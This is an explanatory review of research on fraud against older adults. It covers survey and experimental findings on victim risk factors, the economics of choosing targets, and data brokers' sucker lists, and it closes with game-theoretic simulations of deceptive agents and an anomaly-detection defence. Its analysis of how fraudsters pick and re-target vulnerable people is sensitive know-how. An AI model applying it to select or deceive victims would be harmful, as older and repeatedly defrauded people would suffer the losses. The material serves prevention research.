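*The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of households that had mailed money to fraudsters, whose addresses came from US postal inspectors. Of the 823 people aged 60 or over who answered, 36% reported no fraud in the past year. Some of those answers may have been true, since someone else in the household could have sent the money.

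If some groups are more reluctant than others to admit they were defrauded, a survey can also compare them wrongly. Suppose 10% of younger people and 10% of older people have lost money to fraud. If half the younger victims admit it but only a fifth of the older ones do, the survey will find that 5% of younger people and 2% of older people are victims.

People may also interpret survey questions about fraud differently. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks whether they have been a victim of fraud in the past five years. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) report that the share saying yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022, but they point out that some people may count failed attempts.

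### A simulated government scam

Researchers can avoid these problems by trying to deceive people and watching what they do. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented the US Retirement Protection Task Force, an agency that supposedly looked after files people needed for their Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance. In late 2021 the researchers sent letters and emails about suspicious activity to 644 older people in the Chicago area, and a live agent tried to telephone each of them twice. The participants, who had not been warned about the experiment, belonged to a long-running study of ageing and had an average age of 85.6.

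The researchers counted people as "converted" if they spoke to the agent without scepticism, confirmed that they hadn't changed their account details, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

| | Did not engage | Engaged with scepticism | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 68.5% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Scam awareness, from 1 (high) to 7 (low) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
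| Financial literacy questions answered correctly | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Reported past fraud | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The people who didn't engage neither answered the phone nor called back. Many may have been out, so they weren't necessarily cautious. They had dementia about as often as the people who were converted. Of the 203 who spoke to the agent, 106 were converted, or just over half.

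The converted group stood out most clearly for its low scam awareness, which was roughly half a standard deviation below that of people who didn't engage. The sceptical group had the best financial literacy and the least dementia. Age, education, income, loneliness, depression and trust in other people did not differ significantly between the groups. When Yu and colleagues left out everyone with dementia, the differences in financial literacy and general cognition were no longer significant, but the difference in scam awareness remained.

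Nobody lost money, and a person who only confirmed that they hadn't changed their address counted as converted, so far fewer than 16.4% might have paid. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the digits. But a real fraudster could use the name of a real agency, which would probably fool more people.

### Is there a gullible type?

Shadel and Pak compared 80 victims of investment fraud and 80 victims of lottery fraud with 160 people who said they had never been victims. The two groups of victims had little in common.

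| | Investment victims | Lottery victims |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | More likely to be men | More likely to be women |
| Household | Married | Widowed and living alone |
| Income | $35,000 a year or more | Under $30,000 a year |
| Financial literacy | Better | Worse |
| Outlook | Open to persuasive appeals | "Live for today" |

A survey that pooled these people might find no link between financial literacy and fraud, because the opposite links would cancel out. A second survey, of 125 victims and 258 other people, confirmed the surprising result for investment victims. People who understand investments are probably more likely to have savings to invest and to think they can judge an offer for themselves.

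Both groups were more likely than other people to have gone through a bad event unrelated to the fraud, and more willing to listen to sales pitches from strangers.

Victims don't seem to be unusually trusting either. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 older people in Ontario, 51 of whom said they had been victims. Victims and non-victims reported about the same trust in others. The victims scored somewhat lower on a scale of honesty and humility, which faintly supports the con men's maxim that "you can't cheat an honest man". But this score no longer predicted who had been defrauded once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

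*Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, a study of confirmed victims, all of them students, supports the idea of a gullible type. Each extra point on its gullibility scale was associated with 2.57 times the odds of being a victim. However, people who have recently lost money to a fraudster may well call themselves gullible because of the loss.

### Risk factors and their size

Several other characteristics are measurably associated with fraud. The figures from DeLiema's survey of mail-fraud households are the number of additional frauds people reported in a year.

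| Characteristic | Association | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worse self-rated memory, attention and language | Victims scored 0.65 standard deviations lower | Judges and colleagues |
| Loneliness | 46% more frauds per point on a three-point scale | DeLiema and colleagues |
| Buying both lottery tickets and scratch cards, compared with neither | 50% more frauds | DeLiema and colleagues |
| Answering unknown callers, entering prize draws and similar habits | 44% more frauds per point on a four-point scale | DeLiema and colleagues |
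| Being unable to find $2,000 in an emergency | 30% more frauds | DeLiema and colleagues |
| Willingness to take financial risks | 14% more frauds per point on a five-point scale | DeLiema and colleagues |

The mail-fraud survey had no comparison group of people who had never responded to a fraud. Its figures therefore help explain why some people lose money repeatedly, but may not explain why people lose it the first time. Lottery players reported more fraud, which isn't surprising because half the respondents had fallen for a fake prize, sweepstake or grant. The characteristics in the analysis, including age, sex and income, together explained 23% of the variation.

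Feeling lonely mattered in that survey, but living with others or frequently seeing friends and family made no significant difference. Loneliness made no difference in the simulated scam, perhaps because a call about a pension file doesn't offer companionship. It may matter more in a romance fraud.

The difference in cognition is fairly large by the standards of this research. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-victim would outscore a randomly chosen victim about 68% of the time. People who scored 10 points lower on the scale, which runs from 24 to 120, had roughly twice the odds of being victims. But the victims rated their own abilities after the fraud, which may have shaken their confidence. Better evidence comes from *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*, which found that declining cognition predicted fraud. Even so, *The psychology of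 the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no consensus on how cognition affects the risk.

Cognitive decline may be more dangerous when people don't notice it, because they may see no reason to ask for help. In *Aging, Financial Literacy, and Fraud*, Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2012) found that as older people's cognition declined, their financial literacy and general self-confidence fell, but their confidence in managing their money did not. *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* linked overconfidence in one's financial knowledge to fraud, though its abstract doesn't give the size of the link.

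It is hard to tell whether depression precedes fraud or follows it. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* found that depressed people in the Health and Retirement Study reported more fraud. But victims often become depressed, anxious and ashamed afterwards, according to the review *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*. Depression may also come first, since Leguizamon and colleagues cite a study in which depressive symptoms predicted fraud over the following four years. The order is also hard to establish for risk-taking, because victims become more willing to take financial risks after a fraud than similar people who weren't defrauded. Some victims may be trying to win their money back.

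### Are older people more likely to be victims?

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion* and found no compelling support for the claim that older people fall for fraud more often. If anything, the surveys suggested that fraud was less common among older people, though the reviewers considered the data too flawed to settle the matter. Many psychologists have inferred that older people must be more vulnerable because they tend to do worse on laboratory tests of memory and attention. The reviewers argued that these psychologists may have overlooked things that protect older people in daily life, such as experience and different buying habits.

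*The Age of Fraud* (Toomey, 2023) surveyed people about scams during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that 12% of those aged 25 to 35 had responded to one by clicking a link, paying or giving personal information, compared with 4% of those aged 65 or over. Among those a scammer had approached, the figures were 19% and 7%. But Toomey recruited both groups from websites where people do small online tasks for money. Older people who use such sites are probably more at ease online than most people their age, and the older respondents may also have been less willing than the younger ones to admit a mistake.

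By contrast, in a 2012 survey of Americans aged 40 and over, those over 65 were more likely than those in their 40s to receive fraudulent offers, and more likely to lose money when they did (Gamble, 2017). *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), which used fraudsters' own records of people who paid mail scams, also found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s.

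Some of the disagreement may come from differences in exposure. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* found that older people experienced less fraud overall, because they used the internet and shopped online less. When the researchers compared people with similar online habits, the older ones were more likely to be victims. If this is right, older people will lose some of their protection as they do more online.

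But an experiment that showed the same solicitations to 210 people aged 18 to 84 did not find older people more vulnerable (Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues, *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, 2021). *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that willingness to respond in that experiment did not differ by age, and that older participants saw more risk and less benefit in the offers.

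Who loses money also depends on the type of fraud. In Japan, older people were the victims in 83.7% of the scam cases reported in 2019, according to *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*. Many scammers there impersonate a relative or an official, which may work better on older people than a fake online shop would.

Older people probably don't fall victim to fraud much more often than younger people. It is still unclear whether they are more vulnerable once a fraudster reaches them. There is better evidence that they lose more each time. DeLiema and colleagues cite median reported losses two to three times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults, perhaps because older people have more savings to lose.

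### Lasting traits and temporary states

One of Toomey's respondents was a 32-year-old Californian who was very worried about catching COVID-19 and had only a part-time job. She took out a loan to pay a man who promised her early access to a vaccine, which didn't exist. A personality test a year earlier might have shown nothing unusual about her.

Modic and colleagues cite earlier research that treats falling for a scam as an error of judgement, caused by something that briefly interrupts careful thinking. The bad events that both investment and lottery victims reported fit this view, although victims may remember such events better because they are looking for an explanation. The weak influence of personality also fits it, but much of what personality doesn't explain could be chance, such as which frauds happened to reach someone.

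*Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* (Ebner, Pehlivanoglu and Shoenfelt, 2023) describes research suggesting that a bad mood improves lie detection and a good mood makes people less sceptical. Grief and stress therefore don't necessarily make people worse at spotting lies. A bereavement may be dangerous mainly because it leaves someone wanting company or short of money. The pleasant part of a con, when the friendship is going well and the first profits arrive, may lower their guard more than grief does.

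Some vulnerability does last. In the study by Leguizamon and colleagues, people's answers to six questions about their finances in 2018 predicted fraud they reported in 2022, which a temporary state could hardly explain. In *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues found links between being defrauded and poor working memory, weak inhibition and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. People with these difficulties may often be as distracted as others are only occasionally. To separate lasting traits from temporary states, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and check whether they respond to more frauds after a bereavement or job loss than at other times.

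### Can anyone predict the next victim?

The six-question scale is one of the few that researchers have tested on frauds that happened after people answered it. Leguizamon and colleagues followed 304 people with an average age of 62, of whom 19 later reported fraud. The scale predicted who they would be, but only moderately well. A randomly chosen future victim would have a worse score than a randomly chosen non-victim about 70% of the time. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict who would report fraud.

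| Score in 2018 | Later reported fraud | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 12 | 84 |
| Lower two-thirds | 7 | 201 |

Among people with high scores, 12.5% reported fraud, compared with 3.4% of everyone else. Because so few people reported fraud, the true figure for high scorers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%. A bank that used the scale to decide whom to protect would have selected 84 people who reported no fraud and missed 7 of the 19 who did.

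## How do fraudsters choose targets, and why are victims hit again?

Fraudsters also struggle to predict who will become a victim, and each wrong choice wastes their time or postage. They waste less by letting targets select themselves and by buying records of who has paid before. The trade in those records probably helps explain why so many victims pay again, but it is hard to tell how much.

### Choosing whom to pursue

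In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley treated targeting as a sorting problem. Viable targets are people who will pay if a fraudster pursues them. Pursuing anyone else wastes the fraudster's time, but the fraudster can't be sure which people are viable without trying.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Share of the population who are viable | 0.001 |
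| G | Net gain from pursuing a viable target | $2,000 |
| C | Cost of pursuing someone who never pays | $20 |
| True positive rate | Share of viable targets whom the fraudster pursues | Depends on the cut-off |
| False positive rate | Share of non-viable people whom the fraudster pursues | Depends on the cut-off |

In a population of a million, 1,000 people would be viable. A fraudster who pursued everybody would gain $2 million from them and spend nearly $20 million on the rest. Pursuing everybody pays only if the viable share, d, exceeds C/(G + C), which here is about 1%, ten times the actual share.

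But the fraudster has clues, such as a person's age or address, and can use them to rank people from most to least promising. The average profit per person in the population is then:

d × true positive rate × G − (1 − d) × false positive rate × C

Going further down the ranking raises both rates. A small rise in the true positive rate brings in d × G times that rise, while a small rise in the false positive rate costs (1 − d) × C times that rise. The fraudster should stop when the next step would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when:

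rise in true positive rate ÷ rise in false positive rate = (1 − d)/d × C/G = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

At that point, the next person in the ranking has about a 1% chance of paying, so the fraudster should pursue only people with a better chance than that.

How much this earns depends on how good the ranking is. In one of Herley's examples, the scores follow bell curves, and a randomly chosen viable target ranks above a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. With that ranking, the results for a million people would be roughly as follows:

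| Cut-off | Viable targets pursued | Others pursued | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pursue everybody) | 1,000 | 999,000 | −$18 million |
| Loose | 800 | 165,700 | −$1.7 million |
| Best | 358 | 14,760 | $421,000 |
| Very strict | 51 | 283 | $96,000 |

The best cut-off leaves 642 of the 1,000 viable targets alone, because finding them would mean pursuing too many other people.

Profits fall sharply when viable targets are rarer. If there were only 100 in the million, the fraudster would do best with the very strict cut-off and would find about 5 victims instead of 358. Herley therefore suggests that people could protect others by wasting fraudsters' time, as hobbyists called scam-baiters do by pretending to be interested.

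Fraudsters with little money have to be choosier still. At the best cut-off, about one pursuit in 42 succeeds. Someone who starts with $1,000, enough for 50 failures, has a 30% chance of spending it all before finding a victim. If that happens, they won't know whether their plan was bad or they were just unlucky. A better ranking of targets would help, but it requires many examples of people who paid, which a beginner doesn't have.

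### Can an absurd story be more profitable?

Most people have heard of the Nigerian email scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune in return for help moving it abroad, then asks for fees. Yet Herley found that 51% of the scam emails on one website that collects them mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. The story is invented, so the fraudsters could easily name a different country.

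Herley argues that the emails cost almost nothing to send, while corresponding with the people who reply takes a lot of work. The wording of the email determines who replies, so the fraudster can use it to select targets instead of ranking them. An absurd story puts off people who would otherwise have become suspicious later, after the fraudster had spent hours on them.

Suppose a fraudster could send either of two emails to the same million people, with the same G and C as before:

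| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets who reply | 600 | 200 |
| Others who reply | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Gain | $1.2 million | $400,000 |
| Cost | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Profit | −$800,000 | $360,000 |

The absurd email puts off two-thirds of the victims but 98% of the people who would never have paid. If it had put off two-thirds of both groups, the fraudster would still have lost about $267,000.

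Nobody has shown that real emails work this way. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. The website shows which emails people send. Most of the Nigerian ones might come from beginners who earn very little, and a few fraudsters with more plausible stories might make most of the money.

The Nigerian story also has simpler explanations. Fraudsters may copy friends and relatives who succeeded with it. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, and a gang in Nigeria can more easily arrange a convincing office and a fake minister there than in Romania. To test Herley's theory, researchers would need to know what share of the people who answered each kind of email later paid.

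Romance-baiting doesn't fit the pattern of absurd openings, since a text apparently sent to the wrong number is believable. Herley's formula may explain why. If a victim is worth $200,000 and a failed conversation still costs $20, fraudsters can profit from pursuing anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying. They then have much less reason to put people off, and would have even less if conversations became nearly free.

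### The market in victims' names

American mail fraudsters shared their results through ordinary marketing companies, although Herley assumed that fraudsters wouldn't share because they compete for the same victims. A sucker list is a list of past victims or likely responders that fraudsters share, rent or sell. The records behind these lists can include names, addresses, the date and size of each payment, and sometimes dates of birth, which fake psychics request for a more "accurate" reading.

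Macromark, a list broker in Connecticut, found lists for fraudulent mailers and helped them sell the names of their own victims, taking a commission on the sales. The best list for a fraudulent letter was usually one of people who had already fallen for a similar letter, according to the Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc* (2020). Macromark kept samples of its clients' letters to match them with suitable lists. In 2012, the owner of one list told a Macromark executive that a man had just written about his wife, who had Alzheimer's disease and believed she had won. The owner refused to supply names for any offer that seemed to promise people a large cheque. Macromark continued until 2016 and later pleaded guilty, admitting that its lists had led to losses of at least $9.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm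 Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

Epsilon and KBM Group, two much larger data companies, pooled their clients' customer records and used computer models to predict who else would respond to a particular letter. Epsilon's clients generally had to hand over information about their own customers as well as pay, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Robert Reger and David Lytle* (2022), an indictment of two of its managers. A new fraudster with no examples to learn from could therefore benefit from other fraudsters' experience. Legitimate clients' records went into the models too. Epsilon admitted selling fraudsters data on more than 30 million people, some of it from charities, and agreed to pay $150 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

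According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021), KBM's database covered more than 100 million American households. When a colleague circulated a new client's letters, which promised each recipient a $45,000 cheque, a general manager replied, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." KBM's finance department refused credit to another client because it looked like a scam, but the same manager and a vice president persuaded the department to reverse its decision. KBM agreed to pay $33.5 million into a fund for victims, as well as a criminal penalty.

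Names are a small part of the cost of a fraudulent mailing, but choosing them well can make it profitable. Jessica Heygate, writing for Campaign Asia, reports a list broker's estimate that smaller clients paid around $60 to $70 per 1,000 names from KBM's database. Suppose it costs another 50 cents to print and post each letter, and that victims send $20. A mailing to 1,000 people then costs about $565, of which the names account for about a ninth. If 1% of the recipients pay, the fraudster loses $365, but if a better list raises that to 4%, the fraudster makes $235.

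Victims' data could still be valuable after a fraudster was shut down. According to the indictment, a court ordered one of Epsilon's astrology clients to stop in November 2014. Less than a year later, Lytle offered another potential client data modelled on the first client's victims. A jury convicted Lytle and Reger, and a judge sentenced Lytle to 48 months in prison and Reger to 120. In January 2026 both asked an appeals court to overturn the convictions, according to Konieczny (2026), *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*.

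The indictment also lists cheques from victims, including four that R.H. sent between early August and early September 2016. Three were for $20 and one was for $30. The cheque numbers run from 1030 to 1068, so R.H. may have written 39 cheques in about five weeks, though some presumably paid ordinary bills.

Lists like these let fraudsters model their victims better than the victims model them, even without any skill at reading people. A fraudster who has never met R.H. can know that R.H. often pays for promised prizes. R.H. sees a letter that seems personal and has no way of knowing that thousands of others received it, or why.

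### What the fraudsters' own records show

The US Postal Inspection Service seized the customer databases of four mail-fraud operations, two that sold fake psychic readings and two that promised sweepstakes or lottery prizes. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, matched names and addresses in the combined databases to find people who had paid more than once. They identified 1,383,755 American victims, who lost $347 million in about 11.9 million payments between 1999 and 2018.

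These records avoid the main weakness of surveys, since they include victims who would never admit they paid. They are still incomplete, because the researchers had to leave out 2.8 million payments, worth $49.3 million, that they couldn't match to a person. Some victims therefore probably paid more often than the figures show.

About 62% of the victims paid more than once, and a small group supplied most of the money.

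| Number of payments | Share of victims | Average total loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | About $160 | About 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | $1,771 | 62% |

People in the last group paid an average of 59 times each. They made roughly 62% of all payments and accounted for the same share of the revenue. Their payments were about the same size as everyone else's, so they lost more because they paid more often. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), an early analysis of the same records, found that the 10,000 most frequent payers had each responded between 82 and 562 times.

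Payments stayed small. Sweepstakes victims sent $24 the first time, $22 the second time and about $25 after 20 payments. Psychics' customers sent $20 the first time and $32 the second, and their payments then rose slowly to around $37. These operations collected small sums repeatedly instead of building up to one large sum, as a long con does. The letters usually stated the fee, so the small increases don't show that victims were careful.

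The average gap between payments shortened from 201 days between the first and second payments to 20 days from the twenty-first payment onwards.

Most victims fell for only one kind of fraud. Only 10% paid both a psychic and a sweepstakes operation, and 81% appeared in just one of the four databases. People may be vulnerable to particular stories, such as a promised prize. But brokers also matched mailing lists to similar letters, so many sweepstakes victims may have received few letters from psychics.

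### Older victims

The two psychic operations recorded dates of birth, so the researchers knew the ages of 960,295 victims. People in their 80s made up 15% of these victims but accounted for 27% of the payments and 30% of the losses. The average age at first payment was 61.

The 9% higher risk of paying again for people in their 70s and 80s in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) comes from comparing victims who had already paid the same number of times. A small difference at each payment can add up over a long series. Victims aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely to pay again than those in their 50s. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* found that the odds of falling for several types of scam were higher for people in their 60s and 70s than for those in their 50s, but lower for people over 80.

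The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) concludes from this research that older adults are more likely than younger ones to be victims of mail fraud. The databases can't establish that, because they contain only people who paid. The article acknowledges that the databases don't show how many letters anyone received. If fraudsters sent older people more letters, older people would pay more often even if they were no more likely to fall for each letter.

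### Why do the same people keep paying?

The more times victims had paid, the more likely they were to pay again. About 62% of those who paid once paid a second time, and about 84% of those who paid four times paid a fifth. These figures don't establish that paying makes people more vulnerable, though it may, perhaps because they feel closer to the prize or want to recover what they have spent.

The same pattern can appear even if no victim changes. Suppose half of victims have a one-in-three chance of paying again after each payment, and the other half have a nine-in-ten chance. Most of the first group soon drop out, so the remaining victims are increasingly people who were always likely to continue.

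| Payments so far | Share who paid again, from the seized records | Share who would pay again in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% |
| 3 | 81% | 83% |
| 4 | 84% | 87% |

The close match doesn't prove that there are two such groups, but it shows that selection alone could produce these figures.

Selection could also explain much of the shrinking gap between payments. Someone who pays every 200 days needs 11 years to reach a twenty-first payment, while someone who pays every 20 days gets there in 13 months. Frequent payers will therefore dominate the later averages even if they never speed up. To find out whether individual victims speed up, researchers would have to compare each person's early gaps with their later ones.

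Receiving more letters could have a similar effect. Someone who answers one letter in 50 will pay twice a year if they receive 100 letters a year, and 20 times if they receive 1,000. The case against KBM describes victims who paid a fee and then received a barrage of similar letters. If that is typical, a first payment may lead to others mainly because it attracts more letters, rather than because it makes the person more likely to answer each one.

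There is also some evidence of a lasting trait. From 2021 to 2023, postal inspectors intercepted payments to other mail fraudsters. Langton and colleagues used the senders' addresses for a trial of warning letters, and 1,682 of the 2,253 households in it also appeared in the four seized databases. Those operations had all closed by 2018, so about three-quarters of the households in the trial had apparently gone on to pay someone else. Some may have had new residents, and the old victims' names may have continued to circulate. But a brief lapse of judgement probably doesn't explain payments so many years apart.

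The households' habits fit either explanation. Among survey respondents, 44% of the long-term victims said they frequently entered sweepstakes, compared with 20% of households from which the inspectors had found only one payment. People who enter many sweepstakes may be especially attracted to prizes, but they also give their addresses to more companies.

If the databases recorded every letter sent, researchers could check whether victims answered a growing share of their mail or just received more of it. If extra letters cause most repeat payments, cutting off the supply of names to fraudsters should prevent many of those payments. If a lasting trait of the victims matters more, they will remain at risk from any fraudster who finds them and will need individual protection.

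A fraudster doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because past payments predict future ones either way. Among the households that received no warning letter, 32% of those in the old databases sent money to a mail fraudster again within four months. Of the 90 households recorded as paying only once, 9% did.

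## Can someone who reasons less deeply than a manipulator detect the manipulation?

People are generally poor at detecting lies, and many victims who answer dozens of fraudulent letters never notice the deception. But people can sometimes notice that something is wrong without understanding what the manipulator is doing. Computer simulations suggest that this gives some protection even against an opponent who reasons more deeply.

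### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research on 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Those people knew that some of the statements might be lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without such a prompt, people often don't consider that they might be hearing a lie, and they detect almost no lies. Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment, whom real participants almost never suspect. In this account, which Levine calls truth-default theory, people believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion, and they go back to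 believing if they then find too little evidence of a lie.

Being more suspicious doesn't make people more accurate overall. According to Levine, suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* cites a large replication that found no relationship between how trusting people generally are and how well they detect lies.

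Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, recalls that he first attributed people's habit of believing others to lazy thinking, but later decided it was useful because most people are honest most of the time. For example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 statements a person hears are lies. Someone who believes them all makes 50 mistakes. Someone who judges each one as accurately as people do in experiments will miss about 26 lies and disbelieve about 370 truths. Only about 6% of the statements they reject will be lies. Believing everything is therefore a good policy when lies are rare and do little harm, but a single lie about an investment can cost a person more than they gain from thousands of correct judgements.

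### How a deeper reasoner misleads a shallower one

Depth of mentalizing is the number of steps of "I think that you think that I think" someone can carry out. A level-0 player reacts without modeling the other player's thinking. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and works out what the opponent's actions reveal. A level-2 player knows the opponent is drawing such conclusions and chooses actions to influence those conclusions.

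*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game that shows how this works. One player picks a row in a table of numbers and the other picks a column. The column player gives the row player the number of points where they meet. If the number is negative, the row player gives the points instead. A coin toss decides which of two tables, A or B, they use for the whole game. In the simplest version, only the row player knows which. They play 12 rounds and see each other's choices, but they see the score only at the end.

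| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player treats the column player's choices as random. In table A, this player prefers the top row because it earns 2 points on average, while the bottom row earns only two-thirds of a point. In table B, the bottom row is better by the same amount. To allow for mistakes, suppose that a level-0 player picks the better row 90% of the time.

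A level-1 column player knows this and treats the row as a clue. There is no clue before the first round, so the column player picks the right column, which has the lowest expected loss, 1.6 points compared with 2 for either of the others.

Now suppose that they are using table A and the row player is at level 2. This player deliberately picks the bottom row and loses 2 points. The column player sees the bottom row and updates the chance that they are using table B:

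(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

| Column | Expected cost before the clue | Expected cost after it | True cost if the row player picks bottom again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Right | 1.6 | 1.6 | −2 |

In the second round the column player picks left, expecting to lose less than half a point, and loses 4. The row player can keep picking the bottom row, which makes the column player even more certain of table B. After 12 rounds the row player has won 42 points. Honest play would have won 2, all in the first round. The gap between their scores averages 7 points a round, which matches the average Alon and colleagues report.

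The column player did the arithmetic correctly but considered only two explanations, an honest opponent with table A and an honest opponent with table B. Each new piece of evidence can only shift belief between them, so more evidence makes the column player surer of something false. Simon, who had months of messages from "Emily", was in a similar position.

A deceiver only needs to reason one step deeper than the target. A level-3 column player would see through the bluff, pick right every time and win 2 points a round. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people seem to reason mostly one or two steps deep. This would help explain how manipulators can stay ahead of their targets without being especially good mind readers. People are also more flexible than the simulated players, since someone who has heard of a bluff can start to look for one.

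### When wary people protect trusting ones

A liar may also meet people who expect the lie. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, modelled this using D-Day, when the Allies pretended they would land at Calais and instead landed in Normandy. False messages carry no penalty in the model, so if both sides were fully rational, the Germans would ignore them. Crawford therefore included some "mortal" players, who follow simple rules. Mortal senders either lie or tell the truth, and mortal receivers either believe the message or assume the opposite. The remaining "sophisticated" players know that mortal players exist and choose the best response to the mixture of types they might face.

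*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of lecture slides, gives simple payoffs for the invasion. The Allies score 2 for attacking an undefended Calais, 1 for attacking an undefended Normandy and −1 for attacking wherever the Germans are waiting. The Germans' scores are the negatives of these. Without messages, the Allies can guarantee an average of 0.2 by choosing at random, with a 40% chance of attacking Calais.

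Suppose some German commanders believe what they hear, the rest are sophisticated, and the Allies can't tell which kind they face. If the Allies hint at Normandy and attack Calais, they score 2 against a believer. A sophisticated commander foresees this and defends Calais, so the Allies score −1.

| Share of believers | Allies' average if they always tell this lie | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1 | The lie pays, and believers lose 2 each |
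| 50% | 0.5 | The lie pays, and believers lose 2 each |
| 40% | 0.2 | The lie is no better than choosing at random |
| 20% | −0.4 | The Allies have to be unpredictable, and believers lose only 0.2 on average |

The sophisticated Germans protect only themselves when believers are common. But if believers are rare, the Allies have to avoid lying predictably, so the sophisticated Germans unintentionally protect the believers too, who then lose no more than anyone else.

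In this version, the Allies should do the opposite of what they did. Adding mortal senders to the model can explain their actual feint. Suppose most attackers would go for Calais, the better prize, whatever message they sent. Sophisticated Germans should then defend Calais. An unusually shrewd attacker could feint at Calais and land in Normandy, which would beat both the Germans who believed the feint and the sophisticated ones, who were guarding against a more common trick.

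Wary people protect trusting ones only if the liar can't tell the two groups apart. A fraudster can separate them by buying a sucker list, or by sending an email so absurd that wary people delete it. He then spends little time on anyone who would see through the lie.

### Noticing a deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues developed a defence, called the ℵ-IPOMDP, for players who can't reason as deeply as their opponents. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to model agents who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. The ℵ (aleph) marks opponents that the agent has no model of. The agent can't work out what such an opponent is planning, but it can check whether any opponent it does understand would behave this way.

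The main test was a repeated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Level-0 senders either make random offers or start low and raise their offers after a refusal, up to a limit. A level-1 receiver tries to work out which kind of sender it has. It refuses low offers from a sender that responds to refusals, to push later offers up, but accepts anything from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer.

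A level-2 sender takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly high offer. The type of sender that starts low would hardly ever open that high, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is exactly as likely to make 12 low offers as any other particular series of 12, so the receiver never counts them as evidence of deception when updating its beliefs.

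The new defence adds two tests, which the receiver applies to each kind of sender it knows about:

1. **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates many series of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more. If the real series shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the sender fails.
2. **Total reward.** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned by now from that kind of sender. If its real total falls outside the usual range, the sender fails.

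If a kind of sender fails either test, the receiver rules it out permanently. Once the receiver has ruled out every kind it knows, it concludes that it is facing something outside its models and stops relying on them. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every further offer, however good. This costs the receiver money too, but the level-2 sender can simulate the receiver and predict that greedy offers will lead to these refusals.

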